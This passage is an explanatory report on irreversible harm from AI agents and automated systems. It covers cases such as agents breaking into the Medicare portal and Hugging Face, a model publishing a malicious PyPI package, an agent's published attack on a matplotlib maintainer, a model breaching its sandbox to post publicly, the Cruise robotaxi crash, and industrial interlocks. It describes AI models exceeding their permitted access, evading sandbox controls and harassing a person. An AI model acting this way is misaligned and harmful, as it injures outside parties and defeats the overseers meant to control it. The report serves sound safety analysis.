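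OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and that the minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. The disclosure can't be undone, but most of its consequences can, because knowing the old portal's settings will be of little use once the portal is gone.

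The delay in reporting the access was more serious. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the access. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The portal had presumably been open to anyone else who found the weakness for nearly three months before staff began fixing it, and the agent had needed only about an hour.

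### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and accessed credentials and some internal data.

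They appear not to have destroyed anything, so the harm was mostly disclosure of data. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was marked as a simulation, which reports what a command would do without carrying it out.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the credentials the intruder had reached, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, and its published software was clean.

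Hugging Face did much of this before it knew who the intruder was. On 20 July OpenAI, which had found some of the stolen credentials in its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they had already been revoked, and OpenAI realised only then that its agents had caused the breach. The owner of a stolen key can make it useless without anyone else's help, whereas Citibank needed the lenders or a court to get its money back.

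Hugging Face could not do the same with the internal datasets or the test answers. Test writers can write new questions but can't make the old ones secret again. OpenAI can at least limit what its own models do with the answers, because a language model normally keeps nothing from a run unless its developer trains it on the transcript or saves notes for it. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Investigators need the transcripts, which may still contain material from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face has to trust OpenAI to protect them.

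Cleaning up after a breach can also make it worse. Hugging Face first sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then switched to an open model on its own machines, which kept the many stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company again.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during an exercise that the model took for a simulation. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

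Removing the package stopped further downloads, but 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a place the model had set up, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. The company can replace the credentials and rebuild whatever the model reached, but only after it learns of the breach.

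Anthropic found this incident and two similar ones on 24 July and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation may have relied for three months on credentials that someone else also held.

Anthropic considered another of the three incidents the most serious. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of an exercise. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic did not say what the data was. If it included customers' details, the company would still owe those customers an explanation even after changing its passwords.

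### Leaked credentials that still work

A leaked key that its owner could replace in a minute may keep working for years because nobody notices the leak. The Microsoft link was in public code for 1,069 days. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models found credentials that other people had exposed publicly and used them to get into four accounts on four services. OpenAI found a few more such accounts in its other tests and said it was notifying the owners of the services.

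These cases show that an agent with enough persistence can find leaked keys that still work. We can't tell from them what share of leaked keys stay valid, because OpenAI did not report how many invalid keys its models had tried. People could already search public code for passwords, but most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and few human attackers would have kept going for so long.

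An expiry date limits how long data stays exposed, even if the owner never notices the mistake. Microsoft recommends that Azure sharing links last an hour or less. That is too short for a download link for public models, which has to work for years, and may be why somebody renewed the researchers' link for another three decades. Wiz suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account, so that an overly broad link exposes nothing private.

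### What logs and transcripts can show

To find out whether anyone copied the data, an owner will first check the access logs, which may not exist. According to Wiz, Azure owners had to turn on detailed logging separately for each storage account and pay more for busy accounts. By default, Azure kept only summary counts, for up to 93 days. That is less than 9% of the time the Microsoft link was open, so even a careful search in June 2023 might have left most of that period unexplained.

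Even a complete log can show only that a computer at some address downloaded a file, not what its owner did next or how many further copies they made. An intruder who controls a machine may also be able to alter its logs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that, in the July attack, finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the company. Hugging Face had a good record by ordinary standards, with more than 17,000 logged events, but it was still assessing the effect on customers when it first disclosed the attack.

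Developers often keep transcripts of everything an agent did, including which files it opened, a record that human thieves don't leave. OpenAI found the Medicare access, which the Australian government had not detected, by going back over billions of runs. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs. In September it described a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. That search found the three incidents already disclosed and a fourth, but nothing else as serious.

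The security company whose credentials Claude took is in a better position than Microsoft was in 2023, because Anthropic can use those transcripts to tell it which systems the model entered and what it read there. But the company has to rely on Anthropic's account of its own model's failure, so it matters that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, agreed to review the transcripts.

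Transcripts also cover only the developer's own agents. OpenAI can use its records to see what its agent read on the Medicare portal in June, but not whether anyone else got in through the same opening before September. To find that out, Services Australia has to rely on its own records, which come from the systems that failed to detect the agent.

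## An agent's published attack on a software maintainer and other public statements

Public statements are meant to be read, whereas it's possible that nobody but Wiz ever opened the files behind Microsoft's link. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent soon posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

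### A rejected change to matplotlib

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that AI tools had flooded the project with poor contributions, so it now requires a human who understands any new code. Rathbun, an AI agent, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The agent sent matplotlib a pull request (a proposed code change) that, by its own measurement, cut the time for one operation by 36%.

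Shambaugh closed the request because the maintainers had reserved that task for human beginners. They later decided the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It published the post on its blog and linked to it from the matplotlib discussion. Rathbun's second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the steps of this "counterattack", including "Made it a permanent public record".

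The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The operator claimed to have told the agent to fix bugs and blog about its work, and denied ordering or reading the attack. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied that it "should act more professional". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and they rely partly on the anonymous operator's account.

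### What the apology left in place

The agent apologised in the matplotlib discussion and on its blog. The apology mainly reached Shambaugh, who already knew that the accusations were false. The agent also owed it to readers elsewhere who had followed a link to the attack, and who needed the correction but might never see it.

Some of those readers believed it. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The figure is his impression rather than a survey result, and people who shared the agent's post may already have sympathised with the agent.

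The attack did limited harm. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his own version of events, and he later judged that this had "worked, for now". He reported no lost work or income. He had unusual advantages, since he already knew that the author was a program and had removed much of his personal information from data brokers. He still worries that a future employer might ask an AI system about him, and that the system might find the attack and repeat it.

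### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

The story then led to a second false statement about Shambaugh. On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* by Edwards and Orland, which quoted sentences he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that false content could become "part of a persistent public record".

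Benj Edwards accepted responsibility. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he was ill and had tried to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool, which refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and didn't check it against the original.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew the article that same Friday, but TheWrap dates the removal to Sunday. Both date the editor's retraction to Sunday. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". The site apologised to Shambaugh and later fired Edwards.

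Ars Technica withdrew the article, but another website still carries the full text, including the invented quotations, and Shambaugh himself linked to an archived copy as evidence. Some readers wrongly took the withdrawal to mean that the story of the agent's attack was false. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text with an explanation of what was wrong with it.

He wanted the operator to shut down the agent, but he similarly asked GitHub, which hosted both matplotlib's code and the agent's account, to keep the account so that the public could see what had happened. Copies already existed by then, and deleting the original would have left him to respond to them without that evidence.

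Shambaugh regards the Ars Technica episode as an example of accountability working. The publisher had a reputation to protect, and readers knew whom to blame. Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, so nobody could make them do more than apologise.

### What deletion removes

How much an author can withdraw depends on where the copies are.

| What the author deletes | What disappears | What may remain |
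|---|---|---|
| A web post | The page at its address | Archived copies, reposts, quotations |
| A social media post | The post, usually along with simple reposts | Screenshots, quotations, notifications that people have already read |
| A sent email | The sender's own copy | Every recipient's copy |
| A file in a public code repository | The file in the latest version | Earlier commits, other people's copies, notification emails |

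Rathbun's attack fell under both the first and last rows. The agent published its blog through a public Git repository, so deleting the page would have left the text in the project's history, like the password in the earlier Git example. The agent's first comment linking to the attack had a wrong address, so it deleted the comment and posted another. GitHub normally emails new comments to people following a discussion, and deleting a comment doesn't recall those emails.

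Email programs offer only limited ways to take back a message. Microsoft's Outlook can recall one only when the sender and recipient have mailboxes in the same organisation. The older version of recall could remove only unread messages, while the newer cloud version can also remove opened ones if the organisation allows it. Gmail's "Undo Send" delays a message for up to 30 seconds, after which the sender can't retrieve it. An agent may therefore be able to recall an email to a colleague, but it has at most 30 seconds to stop one to a customer. In an estimate of how people use agents, Anthropic also gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

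Quickly withdrawing a public statement may not undo it, even when nobody copies the text. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. It had been told to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then opened a public pull request.

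OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six during a test by another company and credited OpenAI's model.

OpenAI reported no harm to anyone outside the company, and the contestants clearly gained, but the company lost control over whether and when to publish the idea. The sandbox breach was more worrying than the post, and OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents.

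### The missile alert in Hawaii

A correction can come too late even when the author notices the mistake almost immediately, as happened with a false missile alert in Hawaii that involved no AI. During a drill at 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state. It said that a ballistic missile was on its way, told people to seek shelter immediately, and added "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

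The agency's timeline shows that it cancelled the alert at 8:12. The cancellation kept the warning from reaching more phones, such as those of people getting off a plane, but did not notify people who had already received it.

Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, checked with the National Guard and posted "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter at 8:19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting*. The agency posted its first public denial on social media at 8:20, according to *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The agency did not send a correction through the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

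During the 25 minutes between the last two messages, anyone sheltering without checking social media still had reason to expect a missile. The agency had no procedure for a false alarm and consulted federal officials before sending the correction. A state report, summarised in NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, attributed both the alert and the delay to weak management controls, poor software design and human factors.

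The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later studied 14,530 tweets about the alert. In the 38 minutes before the correction, people tried to make sense of the warning, checked whether it was genuine, passed it on and expressed fear. They posted more tweets in the next 38 minutes. Many were still emotional, and new themes appeared, including anger at the mistake, mistrust of the authorities, and uncertainty about what people should have done. The study misses people who didn't tweet, such as those who were sheltering or driving to find their children.

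Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, told a Senate committee in *Written Statement of Nicole McGinnis* (2018) that the alert caused widespread panic and that the delay made it worse. An FCC (2018) news release warned that false alerts undermine public confidence in the system. The correction couldn't repair that harm and may have added to it, because it confirmed that the state could send a false warning to everybody.

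The agency restored the alert system within five minutes. Under the planning theorists' definition, however, the state to be restored also included what people in Hawaii believed and what they were doing about it, which no command could change. The agency had to send a second message and hope that it reached everyone who had received the first.

### How well corrections work

People who read a correction may still use the false information. In a 1994 experiment, psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint or gas when asked about the fire, for instance why there was so much smoke. Giving people another explanation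 for the fire reduced the effect.

Researchers disagree about how much a falsehood still affects people's beliefs after a correction. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. People who had read a falsehood and a correction still believed the falsehood more strongly than people who had read neither, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. At the lower figure, the average corrected person would believe the claim more strongly than about 77% of those who had never seen it. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of about 0.05, equivalent to roughly 0.1 standard deviations. If the second result is right, a good correction would almost fully reverse a falsehood's effect on belief.

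The two reviews selected different studies, which may explain part of the gap. But both describe experiments in which researchers made sure that participants received the correction. Outside a laboratory, many readers never do. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Kate Starbird and colleagues studied a false rumour on Twitter that a young girl had died while running in the race, and counted about 44 tweets spreading it for every one correcting it. One correction from a popular account could reach more people than hundreds of obscure posts, but such a lopsided ratio suggests that many people saw only the rumour.

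Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, and worse after a delay or after people had heard the claim repeatedly. An agent's prompt apology therefore has some value, but it would have more if the agent put it at the top of the original post, where people following old links would see it.

### When an apology is enough

Most mistaken messages are far less serious than a missile alert or a personal attack. A quick correction is enough for a wrong meeting time, for example.

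The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents work together with real email accounts. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent with the goal of doing random acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer who helped create the Go language. Pike responded furiously in public. Simon Willison, who traced how the email came about, also quoted the project's report that its agents had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing factual errors. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so most of the emails presumably reached nobody. The project later told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

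Reports of these emails describe annoyance and wasted time but no lasting harm, and an apology was probably enough to make up for them. But if an agent sends a pointless email to 10,000 people who each spend 30 seconds on it, it wastes about 83 hours, and an apology to all of them could waste another 83. When the original message was merely useless, the sender may do better to stop the agent and write only to the people who complain.

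That advice would be wrong if the email had contained a false accusation or an incorrect medical dose, because some recipients might act on it. It would also be wrong if the email had harmed someone who never received it. An apology works best when only the person who received the mistake could be harmed by it, which was not true of the post about Shambaugh.

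## A robotaxi collision, industrial equipment and laboratory robots

Hawaii's emergency agency could tell people that its missile alert was false, but no correction can undo a physical injury. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Its software was carrying out a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce risk after a collision.

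### The nine seconds after the impact

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that General Motors was also a client of the law firm, whose report covered almost nothing of Cruise's dealings with General Motors. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who reviewed both investigations in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favorably as possible. That assumption makes the findings against Cruise easier to believe.

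The woman had entered the crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan struck her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
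| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car moved off again, to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detected a problem with the wheels and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software could respond to a collision by keeping the car where it was or by pulling over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) could detect only one raised leg, so the software located her beside the car and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stopped there, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so it set off to look for a better place.

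The car never recognised that a person was underneath it. It stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. If the software had not done so, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet, according to Koopman.

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman argues, from figures in Exponent's analysis, that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The two analyses agree about what happened next. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

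Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed. The car did what it was designed to do after a side impact.

### A fallback is also an action

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when something goes wrong. Koopman points out that it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is less than the name suggests. Reaching such a stop may require the car to drive, which is more dangerous when the car has just hit something it can't identify.

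Cruise had reason to clear the road, because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews, and a car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash. Koopman suspects that criticism of the blockages influenced the design. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if that holds up traffic. In San Francisco the car waited a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, so a ten-second wait would probably have given them time to keep the car still.

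Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it rolled its servers back to older software, which spread the fault. In both cases, people had decided beforehand that a response was safe, and nothing checked whether it was safe in the circumstances.

Reversing the taxi by 20 feet would have returned it to where it first stopped, but it would not have healed the woman's injuries and might well have injured her again. The emergency crew asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed her.

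### What the recall repaired

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had been running the updated software. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars first and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, described the remedy as an over-the-air update.

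The same repair worked for every car but did not help the injured woman. Claims Journal (2024), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that she received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that she had left hospital but that her condition was unknown. The money compensates her but does not restore her health, and nobody could have known the amount beforehand, so the injury is R4 (irreversible) rather than R2 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

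Cruise could have limited the danger to other people much sooner. Koopman criticises it for keeping its fleet on the road after such a severe accident. It paused driverless operations nationwide on 26 October, 24 days after the crash and two days after California suspended its permit. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the accident, but NHTSA found that Cruise's first written report to the regulator left it out. *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) describes a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reporting.

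### Why a machine has no old value to restore

An administrator can return a database to its earlier state by restoring the old values. An operator can also change an industrial machine's settings back, such as a target temperature, but this doesn't restore the condition of the machine or what is inside it.

Suppose an agent sets a heated tank to 90°C instead of 40°C, and an operator notices after the tank has been at 90°C for an hour. (The figures are invented.) The operator can correct the setting in a second. If the surroundings are at 20°C and the tank loses heat in the usual way, its temperature *t* hours later is

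$$T(t) = 20 + 70e^{-t/3},$$

where the 3 stands for a tank that cools fairly slowly. It takes about 3 hours and 45 minutes to get back to 40°C. Many chemical reactions also run roughly twice as fast for every 10°C of warming, so the hour at 90°C did as much to the contents as about 32 hours at the correct temperature. If those contents were a medicine or a food, the operator would have a tank at the right temperature full of a ruined product.

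An operator who vents gas to relieve pressure can't put the same gas back. Metal that heats and cools repeatedly develops small cracks, so each unnecessary shutdown shortens a machine's life, even if it restarts without trouble.

Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A nuclear reactor still produces around 6% of its full heat just after it shuts down, and roughly 0.5% a day later. For a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut the power to their cooling systems, and three of the reactors melted down. If an operator stops the stirring or cooling in a chemical reactor, the reaction may carry on and overheat. An agent that runs such equipment therefore needs an emergency stop that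 cuts off the agent while something else keeps the pumps running.

### How industrial plants guard against irreversible acts

Operators can't count on undoing a mistake, so plants are designed to make mistakes difficult. An interlock, for example, prevents an action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens, and a chemical reactor may have one that keeps its drain valve shut while the contents are under pressure.

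Hazardous plants also have a safety system separate from the one that runs the process. It has its own sensors, controller and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state if a measurement crosses a limit. If the ordinary controls make a dangerous mistake once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred, the two should fail together about once in 1,000 years, provided they fail independently. If both rely on the same pressure gauge, the plant may have an accident the first time the gauge is wrong.

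Cruise's collision system lacked this independence because it located the woman using the same tracking that had just lost her. The check that finally stopped the car used data from the wheels, which was useful even though the software's model of the road was wrong.

Software can also defeat a safety system that it can reach. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now called Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. A switch that only a person at the cabinet can turn is a strong protection against a mistaken agent, as long as it is kept in the locked position.

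Plants use written maintenance permits that specify the equipment, the task and the hours. Before opening a pipe, workers close the valves that feed it and secure them with personal padlocks so nobody else can restart the flow during the work. Operators also start a plant in stages. They may fill a vessel partway, compare its level gauge with a second instrument, and then heat it slowly. If something looks wrong early on, they can still drain the vessel or let it cool with little loss.

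These protections can fail when someone overrides them to finish a job. On 23 April 2004, a worker at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, was cleaning one of a set of nearly identical reactors. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the worker probably went to the wrong one, which was full of hot, pressurised vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. The interlock kept the bottom valve shut, but the plant had air hoses for forcing such valves open in an emergency, and the board concluded that someone had probably used one to override the interlock. The chemical escaped and exploded, killing five workers and seriously injuring three.

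The PocketOS agent made a comparable mistake when it guessed that the volume it was deleting belonged to the test system. At Illiopolis, unlike at Railway, the equipment blocked the command at first. The worker seems to have thought the valve was stuck, but the block was a sign that this was the wrong reactor. Agents can misread a block the same way, as OpenAI's model did when it spent an hour looking for a way around its sandbox. An interlock is therefore much less useful if the agent it restricts can override it.

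### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives advice on using language models, AI agents and other machine-learning systems with operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The document states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings, because they may invent plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough.

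The guidance still allows for AI in factories. It describes models that predict when equipment will need maintenance, which usually run close to the machinery, and language models, which usually work in the business offices on data exported from the plant. It encourages owners to have the plant send data to the AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back. An agent that can only read exported temperatures can still recommend a bad setting, but a person would have to enter it.

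Where AI does control equipment, CISA advises owners to limit how much it actively controls without human involvement, test it on separate equipment first if possible, and make sure the process can return to conventional automation or manual operation. Returning to manual operation may be difficult because, as CISA warns in the same guidance, staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. They may be least prepared after years without a failure, when they have had little practice. CISA recommends keeping up those skills and training staff to check the AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses.

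It also warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. Owners therefore can't make AI safe simply by having it stop the plant whenever it is unsure.

### How a model's plan becomes robot motion

An AI agent's mistakes tend to do less harm in laboratories, since most experiments involve small quantities and researchers expect many of them to fail. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein with the working parts of cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, each a plastic tray with hundreds of small wells. The companies reported that this cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result.

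In a typical system of this kind, the model writes a structured list of mixtures, including the volume of each ingredient and the well it should go into. Ordinary software then checks the list, for example to make sure the machine can dispense the volumes. OpenAI and Ginkgo used such a check to reject experiments that the equipment couldn't carry out. Next, a scheduling program turns the list into instructions for each instrument, such as drawing up 5 microlitres from one well and releasing them in another. Motor controllers convert these instructions into movements. The instruments measure the results, which the model uses to plan the next round.

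Cancelling the plan wastes almost nothing until the robot dispenses the liquid. After that, separating the ingredients is impractical. The automatic check catches impossible instructions but may miss ones that are possible but wrong. For example, if the model specifies 50 microlitres instead of 5 and the well holds 100, the robot will dispense 50.

Some mistakes are reversible because they affect only the records. Suppose the software records every mixture one column to the left of where the robot put it. If the robot's own log shows the true positions, a researcher can correct the labels and keep the experiment. If the robot instead puts the wrong ingredients in the wells, the experiment is lost even if the labels are correct.

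### Grading laboratory mistakes

Waghmare and Sufi place changes to physical state in R3, hard to recover, which is too harsh for a few spoiled droplets and too mild for a fire. Judged by what people could actually recover, typical laboratory errors range from R2 to R4:

| Error | What people can recover | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wastes a common reagent | They can buy more and repeat the experiment, losing some time | R2 |
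| The arm hits an instrument and bends a part | They can usually repair and recalibrate it, though new measurements may not match the old ones exactly | R3 |
| The robot discards or contaminates the only sample from a patient | Nothing, unless someone kept another portion | R4 |
| A reaction overheats and starts a fire | They can replace equipment, but not unique samples or people's health | R4 |
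| A toxic substance escapes near staff | Treatment may limit the harm, but cannot always prevent it | R4 |

Dropping a tray costs a few dollars if it contains a standard solution, but may end a study if it contains the last tissue from a patient who has died. The robot's movement may be the same in both cases, so a system that grades its actions needs information about what is in the tray, just as Railway's software would have needed information showing that the volume held a live database.

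The closest thing to a backup of a sample is a second portion kept in another freezer. Unlike copying a file, though, setting aside part of a sample leaves less to work with. A small biopsy may provide enough material for only a few tests, so the researchers have to decide whether to keep some of it in reserve.

Stopping a laboratory robot is usually safer than stopping equipment in a chemical plant. But a robot that stops halfway through a run may leave living cells outside their incubator, or a heater switched on under a flask. Its designers have to specify what each instrument should do when a run ends early.

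### What models know about laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench*, by Yujun Zhou and colleagues, tests whether models recognise laboratory dangers. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model must identify hazards or predict the consequences of an action. Of the 19 models tested, GPT-4o scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at about 87%, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in the scenarios.

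The gap between those results matters because a laboratory agent has to notice hazards by itself, such as a solvent next to a hot plate, without four possible answers to choose from. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, so the scores are a poor basis for judging a system that a laboratory is buying now.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can name a hazard when asked. A model that knows sodium reacts violently with water may still direct the arm to the wrong shelf or accept a mislabelled bottle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also reports requests to move reactive chemicals in laboratories, though some or all may have been simulated.

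### Damage from a software command

An agent can damage equipment without a robot arm. Most electronic devices depend on firmware, the basic software that runs when they start. If an agent installs the wrong version or interrupts an update, the device may not start, which also prevents it from downloading a fix. Its owner may be able to repair it by connecting special equipment directly to the circuit board.

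A cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022, which did not involve an AI agent, shows how hard such a repair can be on a large scale. The attackers sent commands that overwrote data in the memory of tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Viasat said the electronics were undamaged and a factory reset could restore the modems. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, presumably because that was easier than getting customers to repair modems that couldn't connect to the network.

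Manufacturers can reduce the risk by keeping two copies of the firmware, so that a device returns to the old copy if the new one fails to start. This makes a failed update reversible, as Railway's delayed deletion did for deleted volumes. A second copy can't restore one-time fuses, which are tiny links in some chips that software can burn to make a setting permanent. If an agent burns the wrong fuse, the owner has to replace the chip.

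The accidents described here did not involve language-model agents, so they can't show how often such agents would damage equipment or hurt someone. The Cruise car ran specialised driving software, and people opened the valve at Illiopolis. Public databases of AI incidents wouldn't settle the question either, because they rely heavily on press reports. A deleted company database is likely to make the news, but a hobbyist whose agent ruins a $20 circuit board has little reason to tell anyone, and a factory may prefer not to. A short list of reported accidents would therefore be weak evidence that agents handle equipment safely.

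## Controls for actions that cannot be undone

Industrial plants use interlocks and permits because an explosion cannot be undone. People who let AI agents send money, delete data or write to strangers can use similar protections to prevent harm or limit its size.

A delay holds an action for a set time so that somebody can cancel it. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before destroying a volume. A delay works only if somebody checks pending actions during the wait. Citibank found its Revlon mistake by comparing the previous day's credits and debits, and that comparison might not have shown a wire that was still waiting to go out.

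A cap limits the size of a mistake but does not make it less likely. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had refused transfers above $500, the agent could not have given away about $250,000 of tokens at once. Caps suit payments, trades and bulk deletions better than emails, because a single sentence in an email can do all the damage.

A rehearsal shows what an action would do without carrying it out. An agent can save an email as a draft, try a change on a copy of the system, or list the files that a command would delete. The developer who lost 48,218 live files might have stopped the script after seeing them on such a list. But a rehearsal helps only if it shows the detail that is wrong. Citibank's warning that funds would leave the bank did not include the amount.

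Approval by a second person works best when that person has different information from the first. Three people approved Citibank's payment, and all three misunderstood the software in the same way. Someone who knew nothing about the software could have caught the error by comparing the outgoing total with the $7.8 million that Revlon had supplied.

Narrower permissions can remove an agent's ability to take an action that cannot be undone, as when banks give agents read-only access to accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent write anywhere on its devices to install security updates. An insider asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the evidence of who has been on the network. If the agent could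 write only to the folders that updates need, it could not delete the logs.

### When a delay is worth its cost

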